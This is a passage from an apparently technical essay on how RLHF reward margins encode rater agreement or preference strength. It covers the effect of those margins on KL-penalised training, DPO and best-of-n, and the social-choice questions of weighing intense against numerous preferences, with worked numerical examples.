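Across pairs, the correlation between strength and agreement was 0.29. The perfect scores don't mean that HelpSteer3's raters always agreed, because the audit excludes cases where the remaining raters were split.

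The dataset's own filtering probably explains the whole pattern. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filtered the *HelpSteer3-Preference* ratings as in HelpSteer2, so the remaining data include a dissent only when a pair's three ratings are 1, 1 and −1, or −1, −1 and 1. When the other two raters state anything stronger than "slightly better", the held-out rater can't disagree, because the filter has removed every pair on which one did.

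The audit's totals fit this explanation exactly. If each pair has three ratings, and a unanimous pair contributes all three as held-out ratings while a split pair contributes only the dissenter's, then 2,467 pairs and 7,165 held-out ratings imply 2,349 unanimous pairs and 118 split ones. In the weakest group, 3.65% of 3,236 ratings disagreed, which is also 118. The perfect scores for strong ratings would have appeared even if strength had nothing to do with agreement. A fair audit would need the ratings from before the filter.

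Even an audit on unfiltered ratings would not establish what the ratings measure. Khorasani and colleagues say that their audit can't distinguish a larger preference from a less noisy one and doesn't show that the steps between rating levels are equal.

The meaning of a label such as "better" may also depend on who trained the raters. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI supplied the raters for general, science and coding prompts, and their combined ratings cluster around −2 and 2. Another company, Translated, supplied the raters for prompts in other languages, and their combined ratings cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. If the training was the cause, "better" from a Scale AI rater could mean the same as "slightly better" from a Translated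 rater.

### Choices that would reveal intensity

A gamble measures how strongly someone prefers one answer to another without asking her to rate the strength or comparing her with other raters. The user who asks how long she has to appeal a court decision can get a right date, a wrong date, or advice on where to look it up. The experimenter offers her a choice between the advice for certain and an answer that is right with probability q and wrong otherwise, and varies q. Suppose she takes the advice when q is 90% and the gamble when it is 95%. Her break-even probability is then between the two, so compared with getting the advice, a wrong date is between 9 and 19 times as bad for her as a right date is good.

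Gambles within one prompt don't show how the lease compares with the caption. To compare them, the experimenter could tell a user who asked both questions that she will get the better response to only one, and let her pick which. If she picks the lease, the gap between the two lease responses matters more to her. Repeating this over many pairs of prompts would use choices with real consequences to produce the ranking that ResponseRank is meant to infer from response times. The ranking still wouldn't allow comparisons between people. A common measure, such as the waiting time suggested in the previous section, would put different people's answers on one scale, though a biased one.

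With such measurements for a few hundred pairs, a developer could choose pairs with similar agreement rates, say between 65% and 75%, and check whether stated strength or response time predicts the measured gaps among them. Kaufmann, Khorasani, Echenique and their colleagues did not run this test on chatbot responses. The money-and-delay choices come closest, but they involve no chatbot responses. The test is difficult partly because it needs raters who asked the questions themselves, since a crowdworker who judges answers to a stranger's question about a lease loses nothing if the answer is wrong.

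## What policy training does with the size of a margin

Reward margins affect users only through the policy, the language model trained on the reward model's scores. If that training used only the order of the scores, it would matter little whether a margin of 3 stood for annotator consensus or strong preference. How much the distinction matters therefore depends on the training method.

### Scores against a penalty

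RLHF usually maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the language model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit errors in the reward model. It equals β times the KL divergence between the policy π and the reference π₀. For one prompt, training looks for the policy that maximises

average over the policy's responses y of [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

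To find the optimum, move a little probability from response B to response A. The average score changes in proportion to the margin m = r(A) − r(B), and the penalty changes in proportion to β times the difference between log(π(A)/π₀(A)) and log(π(B)/π₀(B)). At the best policy the two changes cancel, which gives

π(A) / π(B) = ( π₀(A) / π₀(B) ) × e^(m/β)

So the policy's odds of giving A instead of B are the reference model's odds times the exponential of the margin divided by β.

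If the margin m is the log-odds of an agreement rate, e^m is the odds that a rater prefers A to B, and policy training multiplies the reference model's odds of giving A instead of B by those odds raised to the power 1/β. A 60–40 split multiplies the reference odds by 1.5 at β = 1 and by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, at β = 0.1. The table shows how often the policy gives A instead of B if the reference model gives both equally often.

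| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 98% | 98% | 99.96% | almost 100% |

Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Developers usually choose β by trying several values, so only the relative sizes of the margins can matter.

### Matching the population's split

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the policy should reproduce the raters' split. They call a policy preference matching if it gives each response a probability proportional to e^r(y), so that its odds between two responses equal the raters' odds. This requires margins that encode agreement, because e^m is a ratio of votes only if the margin m is a log-odds. They require preference matching only for prompts where the answer is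 a matter of opinion. A policy that matched the split on the question about combining medicines would leave out the dangerous interaction 30% of the time.

The KL penalty achieves preference matching when β = 1 and the reference model gives all responses equal probability, which no real language model does. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, but the reference gives A 1% of the time and B 99%. At β = 1, the trained policy gives A 1.5% of the time. Lowering β to 0.081 would raise that to 60%, but a pair for which the reference gives A 10% of the time would need a β of 0.156. If the reference already gives A 70% of the time, no β works, because a positive margin can only raise A's share.

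Dropping the KL penalty doesn't help, because the policy with the highest average reward then gives A every time, even if only 51% of raters prefer it. With the penalty, a response that the reference model almost never gives stays rare unless its margin is large, even when most raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the policy ignores one side completely, preference collapse. They show that it persists if a developer replaces the KL divergence with another f-divergence.

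They replace the penalty with a bonus for variety, maximising the average of r(y) − log π(y). Moving probability from B to A as before now gives m = log(π(A)/π(B)), so the policy's log-odds exactly equal the raters', whatever the reference model. They prove that no other bonus of this kind works, apart from variants whose extra terms leave the optimum unchanged.

The pure version fails on real text because a language model can produce an enormous number of strings, most of them gibberish, and the bonus favours spreading probability over them. Perplexity measures how improbable the words of a text are, so a lower value usually means more natural text. When OPT-1.3B, a small open model, was trained this way, its perplexity rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. The practical version therefore applies the bonus only to responses that are likely enough under the reference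 model, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest.

To test this conditional version, they measured how far the policy's odds between two sampled responses were from the reward model's odds. The average divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B at β = 1 and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B at β = 0.1, which they report as improvements of 29% and 41%. The best improvements at the opposite settings are 13% for Llama at β = 0.1 and 24% for OPT at β = 1. They also treat the score divided by β as the reward, so at β = 0.1 the target for a pair that raters split 60/40 is 98% instead of 60%. At β = 1, the average length of the Llama answers rose from 108 to 254, and the answers became less varied by the paper's entropy measure, although the bonus was meant to increase variety.

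A more basic difficulty with comparing two particular strings is that a model can strongly favour one wording without favouring one opinion. Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and found that the model usually gave one of the two nearly all of the probability, which they take as evidence that preference collapse happens in practice. They suspect that length is the cause, because a response's probability is a product with one factor per token (a word or part of a word) and so shrinks quickly with length.

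When a user asks for a drink suggestion, a reference model might suggest tea half the time, always in the same words, and coffee the other half, in any of 1,000 equally likely wordings. The tea response is then 1,000 times as probable as any one coffee response. If 60% of raters prefer coffee, regardless of wording, training with the KL penalty at β = 1 produces a policy that suggests coffee 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. The pure variety bonus instead makes each coffee wording 1.5 times as probable as the tea response, so the policy suggests coffee 1,500 times as often as tea. A developer who wants to match a population's opinions has to decide which responses count as the same answer, and neither the scores nor the reference model determines this.

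### Picking the best of several samples

Some methods do not use the size of a margin. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n responses from an existing model, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. Any increasing transformation of the scores, such as cubing them, exponentiating them or replacing them with ranks, leaves the same response with the highest score.

If a model produces A and B equally often and A has the higher score, best-of-4 sampling returns B only when all four samples are B, which happens 1 time in 16. This is true whether the margin is 0.004 or 4. The size of the margin also has no effect when a developer uses scores only to pick the best and worst of several samples and then trains on that pair with plain direct preference optimization (DPO).

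*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* measures agreement by order alone, partly on the grounds that policies depend largely on the ordering of rewards. That holds when the penalty is weak and the reference model doesn't strongly favour either response. In the β = 0.1 column above, the policy gives the preferred response more than 98% of the time at every agreement rate from 60% upwards. A supporter could add that a developer who needs only the right order doesn't need to know what a margin of 3 means.

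The order, however, depends on what the reward model learned. In the first section's lopsided population, 60% gain a little from A and 40% lose a lot. A model trained with the plain loss scores A higher, so best-of-4 would return A 94% of the time. A model of average utility scores B higher, so best-of-4 would return A only 6% of the time. Using only the order therefore avoids the dispute about how far apart two responses are, but not the dispute about which one is better.

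Best-of-n selection lets small reward-model errors decide which response it picks. A margin of 0.004 means that raters are split almost exactly in half, and a slightly different training set could have reversed it. Training with a KL penalty at β = 1 would barely shift the policy over such a margin, but best-of-n picks the higher-scoring response just as it would if raters were unanimous.

### When relative sizes matter

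The KL penalty makes every departure from the reference model costly, and the sizes of the margins determine which departures are worth the cost. Take the misplaced comma, where 98% of raters prefer the correct text, and the warning about combining medicines, which 70% prefer. Suppose the reference model gives the better answer only 1% of the time on each prompt. After training, the policy gives it this often:

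| Better answer | Margin | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct comma | 3.89 | 33% | 96% | almost 100% |
| Warning about medicines | 0.85 | 2% | 5% | 98% |

At β = 0.5, training with agreement margins fixes the comma but includes the warning in only 5% of answers. The all-threshold ordinal loss produces margins that follow average stated strength, 1.15 for the comma and 2.31 for the medicines. Training with these margins at the same β gives the correct comma 9% of the time and the warning 51% of the time. Supporters of the intensity view can cite this difference to show that what a margin measures affects the trained policy's answers.

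A developer could instead lower β to 0.1, and the policy would then give the warning with either kind of margin. But a weaker penalty also lets the policy move further towards answers the reward model mistakenly scores too highly, which limits how far she can lower β. The size of the margin therefore matters little when the reference model already gives the better answer fairly often, but it does matter when training has to make a rare answer common.

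The size of a margin also matters when the outcome is uncertain, as with the chatbot that might name the wrong deadline for an appeal, and when a developer ranks responses by the low end of a reward distribution. It matters too when a developer adds a safety score to a helpfulness score, because which response scores higher in total can depend on how large the safety gap is compared with the helpfulness gap.

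### Stated strength in direct preference optimization

DPO inverts the formula for the optimal policy and treats β times the change in the policy's log-odds between two responses as the reward gap. Khorasani and colleagues require a gap of 1, 2 or 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". They trained policies with both scores from the section on comparison data: the whole-residual score, (gap − required gap) / noise, and the advantage-only score, gap / noise − required gap.

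Both versions use the loss −log σ(score). When a rater calls a response much better, the advantage-only score is positive only if the gap exceeds 6 at noise 2, or 1.5 at noise 0.5. The whole-residual score is positive only if the gap exceeds 3, whatever the noise. In that version the noise affects how strongly a pair influences training, so at the threshold a pair with noise 2 has half the influence of a pair with noise 1. The paper's theorem on identifying the noise covers only the whole-residual version.

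The small network predicts the noise for each prompt. It learns from the reward gaps of five auxiliary policies, each trained on four-fifths of the prompts and applied to the rest. The network tends to assign a prompt more noise when the gap is smaller than the stated strength requires, and less noise when the gap is larger. The noise stays fixed while the final policy trains.

The change per token that a given gap requires depends on the length of the response. With their β of 0.05, a gap of 3 requires the log-odds between two responses to change by 60. If training reaches it by making only the preferred response more probable, a 600-token answer needs an increase of 0.1 in log-probability per token and a 100-token answer needs 0.6, so the same "much better" requires six times as large a change per token in the short answer. Their length-normalised version divides each response's change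 in log-probability by its number of tokens and multiplies by a constant (18.2 on HelpSteer3), so a gap of 3 needs about 0.16 per token at any length.

Each policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on HelpSteer3, and it was compared with one trained by ordinary DPO for the same number of steps. The table also includes SimPO, an earlier variant of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens, uses one constant margin and ignores how strongly annotators said they preferred a response.

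| Method | Uses stated strength | Adjusts for length | Win rate, 400 prompts | Win rate, 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with required gaps | Yes | No | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Advantage-only | Yes | No | 54.5% | 53.3% |
| Whole-residual | Yes | No | 59.4% | 55.8% |
| SimPO | No | Yes | 61.0% | 58.9% |
| Whole-residual, constant noise | Yes | Yes | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| Whole-residual, learned noise | Yes | Yes | 68.0% | 65.3% |

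The last method is clearly the best in this setting. The 800-prompt result is safer to quote because the 400 prompts were used to select the method. Its answers were also slightly shorter than DPO's, so it didn't win by writing more. Its win rate against the constant-noise version was 57.7% (95% interval 54.3% to 61.0%), so the learned noise contributed something.

The evidence that stated preference strength contributed is much weaker. Without length normalisation, the three methods that use strength gained between three and six points over DPO on the 800 prompts, and the interval for the advantage-only version includes 50%. On a smaller model with one billion parameters, required gaps without the noise network won 50.6% of the time, which is essentially no gain. At eight billion parameters, SimPO, which does not use strength, beat all three methods, and the soft targets of Kim and colleagues,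 which do use it, lost to plain DPO with a win rate of 45.8%. Without a comparison to a length-normalised policy with learned noise and no strength labels, it is unclear how much of the 65.3% depends on raters' stated preference strength.

The win rates also come from a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, which is itself trained on preferences. A policy wins a prompt if this judge scores its answer higher by any amount, so a win on a photo caption counts the same as a win on a lease clause. If the judge learned mostly annotator agreement, the experiment shows that the new policy gives answers more people would prefer, but not whether the gains came on the prompts where people care most.

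In another check, a different kind of judge, GPT-4.1, compared each policy's answers to 805 instructions with stored answers from GPT-4 Turbo, using a win rate that corrects for length. The best method won 21.6% of the time, its constant-noise version 17.8%, DPO 16.4% and DPO with required gaps 15.7%. These figures have no error estimates, and every policy in the main comparison comes from a single training run, so gaps of a point or two mean little. The best method's lead is large enough to take seriously, and it holds under both judges.

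## Whether strong preferences should outweigh numerous ones

Suppose a developer could measure how many users prefer a response and how much each of them cares. She would still have to decide what to do when many people mildly prefer one response and a few badly need the other. That is a moral question about how to weigh one person's interests against another's, so no dataset can settle it.

### The Pell Grant under two rules

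In the college-admissions example of Siththaranjan and colleagues, including information about the Pell Grant lowers utility by 0.1 for each of the 80% of users who don't come from low-income families and raises it by 10 for each of the 20% who do. A developer who maximises expected utility includes it, and would do so as long as each low-income student gained more than 0.4, because the other users are four times as numerous and lose 0.1 each.

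An ordinary reward model ranks responses by Borda count, which ignores how much a response is worth to each person when there are only two responses. The information wins 20% of comparisons whether it is worth 0.4 or 4,000 to a low-income student.

With more responses, the Borda count registers some intensity through each rater's percentiles, as Proposition 3.5 of Siththaranjan and colleagues states:

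BC(a) = average over raters h of F_h(u_h(a))

Here u_h(a) is rater h's utility for response a, and F_h(x), the share of all responses that she values at x or less, can't exceed 100%. Suppose the chatbot could give thousands of answers, and a student's utilities for them follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

| Utility of an answer | −0.1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
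| Percentile in her list | 46% | 50% | 84% | 98% | almost 100% |

Raising an answer's utility from 0 to 2 moves the answer up 48 percentage points, but raising its utility from 2 to 10 moves it up only 2 more.

If every student has this spread, the grant information has a Borda count of 0.8 × 0.46 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.57, against 0.50 for leaving it out, so the reward model now scores the information higher. But if the high-income students hardly care which answer they get, so that their utilities have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the same loss of 0.1 puts the information at their 16th percentile and its Borda count falls to 0.33. Their preferences then prevail because they care less about everything. The Borda count measures each preference against that person's own spread of preferences, which removes most of the difference between people who care a lot and people who care a little.

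Percentiles also depend on which answers the developer sampled. Adding fifty paraphrases of one answer would increase the number of places between a response ranked above them and one ranked below. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), describes a proof that near-duplicate responses can also change the scores that Bradley–Terry training assigns. The proposed remedy gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others.

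### Harsanyi's case for adding up utilities

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for summing utilities in 1955. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, rely on his theorem to justify maximising a weighted sum. The theorem assumes that society's preferences over gambles obey the same axioms as a rational person's, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is.

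The first premise means that a fifty-fifty gamble between two prospects is worth the average of their social values. The second means that a prospect's social value depends only on people's expected utilities. Only a weighted sum of those utilities, plus a constant, satisfies both.

Average percentiles fail this test. Suppose a low-income student is indifferent between an answer worth 10 and a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of an answer worth 100 and 0 otherwise. Nobody else is affected. By Harsanyi's second premise, society is indifferent too. In percentiles, the sure answer is worth almost 100% and the gamble about 55%. A developer who maximises average percentiles would therefore prefer the sure answer, overriding the student's own view of the risk.

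However, the theorem doesn't specify the weights, and equal weights treat people equally only if everyone's utilities are in the same unit. The theorem also concerns utilities that people reveal by choosing between gambles. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), which also defends utilitarian aggregation for language models, acknowledges that its utilities are over sure outcomes instead. Any utility that a developer infers from how consistently raters choose is also over sure outcomes.

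In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether a nearly indifferent majority should prevail over a minority that feels intensely. In such cases, majority rule would impose a large loss on some people for a small gain to others. Dahl took this objection seriously but doubted that constitutional rules could identify such cases.

### Arrow's doubts about comparing people

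Kenneth Arrow, whose *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) founded the modern theory of collective choice, held that comparisons of utility between people have no meaning. This matters in the Pell Grant example, where multiplying every high-income student's utilities by 30, so that the information lowers her utility by 3 instead of 0.1, changes none of her choices but changes the average effect of including the information from +1.92 to −0.4.

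This objection is strong against fine comparisons and weaker against coarse ones. Few people would believe that a moment's irritation harms a rich student as much as learning how to pay for college helps a poor one. Evidence other than choices between responses, such as who enrols and who drops out, supports that judgment. No comparable evidence exists for two users who disagree about the tone of a poem.

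Counting how many people prefer each answer also protects against a small group with extreme preferences. Suppose 1% of users would each gain 1,000 if the chatbot endorsed their conspiracy theory, and everyone else would lose 5. The average gain is 10 − 4.95 = 5.05, so a developer who maximises expected utility would make the chatbot endorse it. Siththaranjan and colleagues think regression on utilities might serve the low-income students better, but warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

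According to Halpern and colleagues, the drawback of this protection is that the Borda count favours broad acceptance over strong support, so it tends to pick compromise answers that no group strongly opposes. Critics object that this rewards bland answers.

### Giving everyone the same range, or charging for strong votes

One compromise is to rescale each rater's utilities so that her worst response gets 0 and her best gets 1, and then average. This limits how much any fanatic can count, but it assumes that everybody has equally much at stake. With two responses it is just a head count, because each person's favourite gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the grant information loses by 80% to 20%. Adding an answer that nobody wants, such as a wrong application deadline, changes the result:

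| Response | High-income utility | Rescaled | Low-income utility | Rescaled | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the grant out | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Include the grant | −0.1 | 0.99 | 10 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Wrong deadline | −10 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Including the wrong deadline lets high-income students show that they care little about the grant. But a developer could get either result by including or omitting it, and Arrow objected to such rescaling for this reason.

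Quadratic voting is another compromise. Each person gets a budget of, say, 100 credits, and casting v votes on a question uses v² credits. Because each extra vote uses more credits than the last, people do best to cast votes in proportion to how much they care about each question. A student who cares only about the grant can cast 10 votes on it, while one who cares equally about four questions can cast 5 on each. Among 100 students, the 20 from low-income families could cast 200 votes for the information. The other 80 could block it only by casting more than 2.5 votes each, which would use over six credits per student.

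Giving each person a fixed budget of credits assumes that a credit is worth the same to everyone, so a person who cares intensely about every question can't show it. Charging money instead would remove that limit but give more influence to the rich, which would defeat the purpose.

Developers can also consider how evenly utility is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the even response has higher Nash welfare, which is the product of utilities (2 × 2 against 3 × 1). A developer who uses this rule gives extra weight to people who would otherwise get little, whether or not they feel strongly. The survey reports that one comparison per person isn't enough to determine which response has higher Nash welfare, but two are enough under mild structural conditions.

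### What raters gain by misreporting

Raters who know how a developer will combine their answers can misreport their preferences to help the response they favor. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this is a known weakness of the Borda count. Suppose three raters rank three responses in the order B, A, C and two rank them A, B, C. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, B gets 8 points and A gets 7. If the two who prefer A falsely rank C above B, B drops to 6 and A wins with 7. In a preference dataset, they would pick C in every comparison with B.

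Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response gives them a simple way to cheat. When ratings serve as weights, supporters of a minority view can gain influence by rating every mild preference "much better." If the majority does the same, the weights cancel out. The developer is then in effect counting votes again, and the ratings no longer show how strongly anyone feels.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that estimate each rater's utilities and then seek a policy with high average utility. In one example, a rater exaggerates a preference about a feature that matters to nobody, herself included, and the resulting policy has almost no value to the group. The paper also proves that with n raters, any strategyproof method, meaning one where nobody can gain by misreporting, can do n times worse than the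 best policy. The proof uses a classic theorem, which implies that such a method must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options.

These are worst cases, and under extra assumptions Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They estimate each rater's utilities separately and take the median, which an exaggerating rater can barely change. They prove that the gain from lying shrinks as each rater labels more examples, and that the policy approaches the best average utility as the number of raters and labels grows. But the second guarantee can't hold for a population as lopsided as the chatbot's users, because the median student loses 0.1 from the grant information and a median rule therefore leaves it out.

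Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a trade-off between preventing exaggeration and giving strong preferences more weight. They remove the gain from exaggerating by reducing each person's preference on each question to for or against. Another strategyproof method draws one person at random and follows her preferences. She has no reason to lie, because her answers matter only if she is drawn. Neither method lets a strong preference outweigh someone else's weak one.

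Raters' incentive to lie about their preferences depends on who they are. A crowdworker judging answers to a stranger's prompt gains little by lying, but users whose clicks shape the chatbot they use every day have more reason to, as does an organised campaign.

### How much utility rankings can lose

A developer may accept average utility as the goal and still have only comparisons to learn from. Distortion measures what she could lose. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of what she chose, in the worst population she might face. Suppose we add 0.1 to every student's utilities so that none are negative. Leaving out the grant information then gives an average of 0.1 and including it gives 2.02, so following the majority costs a factor of 20. (If we add 1 instead, the factor is 2.9, though nobody's preferences have changed. Distortion depends on where zero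 is.)

In the classic theory, where voters always choose what they prefer, the distortion of the Borda count has no limit. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, get far better results by assuming that people choose noisily. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and she picks A over B with probability σ(k(u(A) − u(B))), where the scale k is the same for everybody. They show in Theorem 3 that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

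(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

even with unlimited users. They prove that the Borda count's distortion is at most the square of this number, and always above the number itself.

| Scale k | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
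| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The formula compares how much a tiny utility difference and the largest possible one shift the choice probability per unit of utility. At k = 5, the shift is 1.25 for the tiny difference and 0.49 for the largest, so small preferences count up to 2.53 times as much as they should.

The proof builds a population like Dahl's. Suppose 2.5% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and all others at 0.01. At k = 5, users in the majority choose almost at random, so each pair splits 50–50 and nobody can tell from the labels which response is special. Yet the special response has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other.

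Nash learning, which Munos and colleagues proposed as an alternative to reward models, achieves the best possible guarantee (Theorem 7). It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat in a vote. Since the utility-maximising response can't beat that mixture, its average utility can exceed the mixture's by at most a factor equal to the ratio of the two slopes.

Adding the same noise to the Pell Grant example changes the result. Suppose we divide the students' utilities by 10, so the information is worth 1 to low-income students and −0.01 to the others. At k = 5, low-income students pick the answer with the information 99.3% of the time, and the others pick it 48.8% of the time because they barely care. The information then wins 59% of all comparisons, so counting heads gives the same answer as expected utility. Counting heads fails the low-income students only if the others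 reliably act on a trivial preference. Raters do seem reliable about some trivial things, such as a misplaced comma. If so, it is wrong to assume one scale for everybody, and the limits in the table don't hold.

Gölz and colleagues found a worse problem when the policy has to stay close to a reference model. Suppose 97% of users value responses a, b and c at 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 3% value b at 1 and the others at 0. With k = 5, b beats c in 3.6% of comparisons and a beats c in 3.2%. If almost all comparisons include c, the reward model scores b above a, even though a's average utility is 0.19 and b's is 0.03. If the reference model almost never gives c, training then settles on b, so a tiny minority with an intense preference gets too much weight. Theorem 6 shows that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with k in this way.

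Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential growth to the mismatch between the responses that people compared and those the reference model gives. (Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) For RLHF with clipped rewards, they find that, in a representative case, distortion grows in proportion to k times a measure of the mismatch. With no mismatch, RLHF matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor. They conclude that diverse preferences alone don't usually make RLHF fail. This is encouraging for developers who collect comparisons on their own model's responses, but the analysis again assumes that users' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

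### When users can get different answers

Strong preferences and numerous ones conflict only if everyone has to receive the same response. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) drops that requirement, because a chatbot with user accounts has some information about who is asking. Its method learns one policy that responds to a user's group memberships, which may overlap, and asymptotically matches the optimal distortion bound within every group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the policy can give, the group's distortion approaches 1. With data on family income, a chatbot could mention the grant only to students from low-income families.

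One test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. The method's distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The test measures welfare by averaging ratings, so it treats one drinker's 4 as equal to another's. The developer must also choose the groups in advance, and people may not want a chatbot to infer their income.

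### Taste, fact and safety

Several researchers would make the rule depend on the kind of question. Xiao and colleagues want a policy to reproduce the raters' split only on matters of opinion. Halpern and colleagues criticise the usual practice of treating conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common truth. That assumption suits factual questions but misrepresents disagreements about taste, since neither side is mistaken when half of a poem's readers love it and half dislike it.

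On a factual question, votes should be weighted by how likely each rater is to be correct, rather than by the number of supporters or the strength of their feelings. If raters err independently, the best weight is the log-odds of the rater's accuracy, which is 2.94 for someone who is right 95% of the time and 0.85 for someone who is right 70% of the time. One rater of the first kind should therefore outweigh three of the second. Stated strength helps only if confident raters are more often right.

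Safety is a reason to limit the harm that a higher total utility can justify. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive training targets that maximise average utility subject to a cap on the harm to any person or group, measured against a model that picks between two responses at random. In the conspiracy example, always endorsing the theory leaves each of the 99% worse off by 2.5 than a random choice would. If the cap is 1, the chatbot can endorse the theory at most 70% of the time. That is still far too often, so a developer who cares about such cases needs a much tighter cap or an outright ban. The limit on endorsements also depends on how much harm people report. If the 99% claimed to lose 50 each instead of 5, the limit would fall to 52%.
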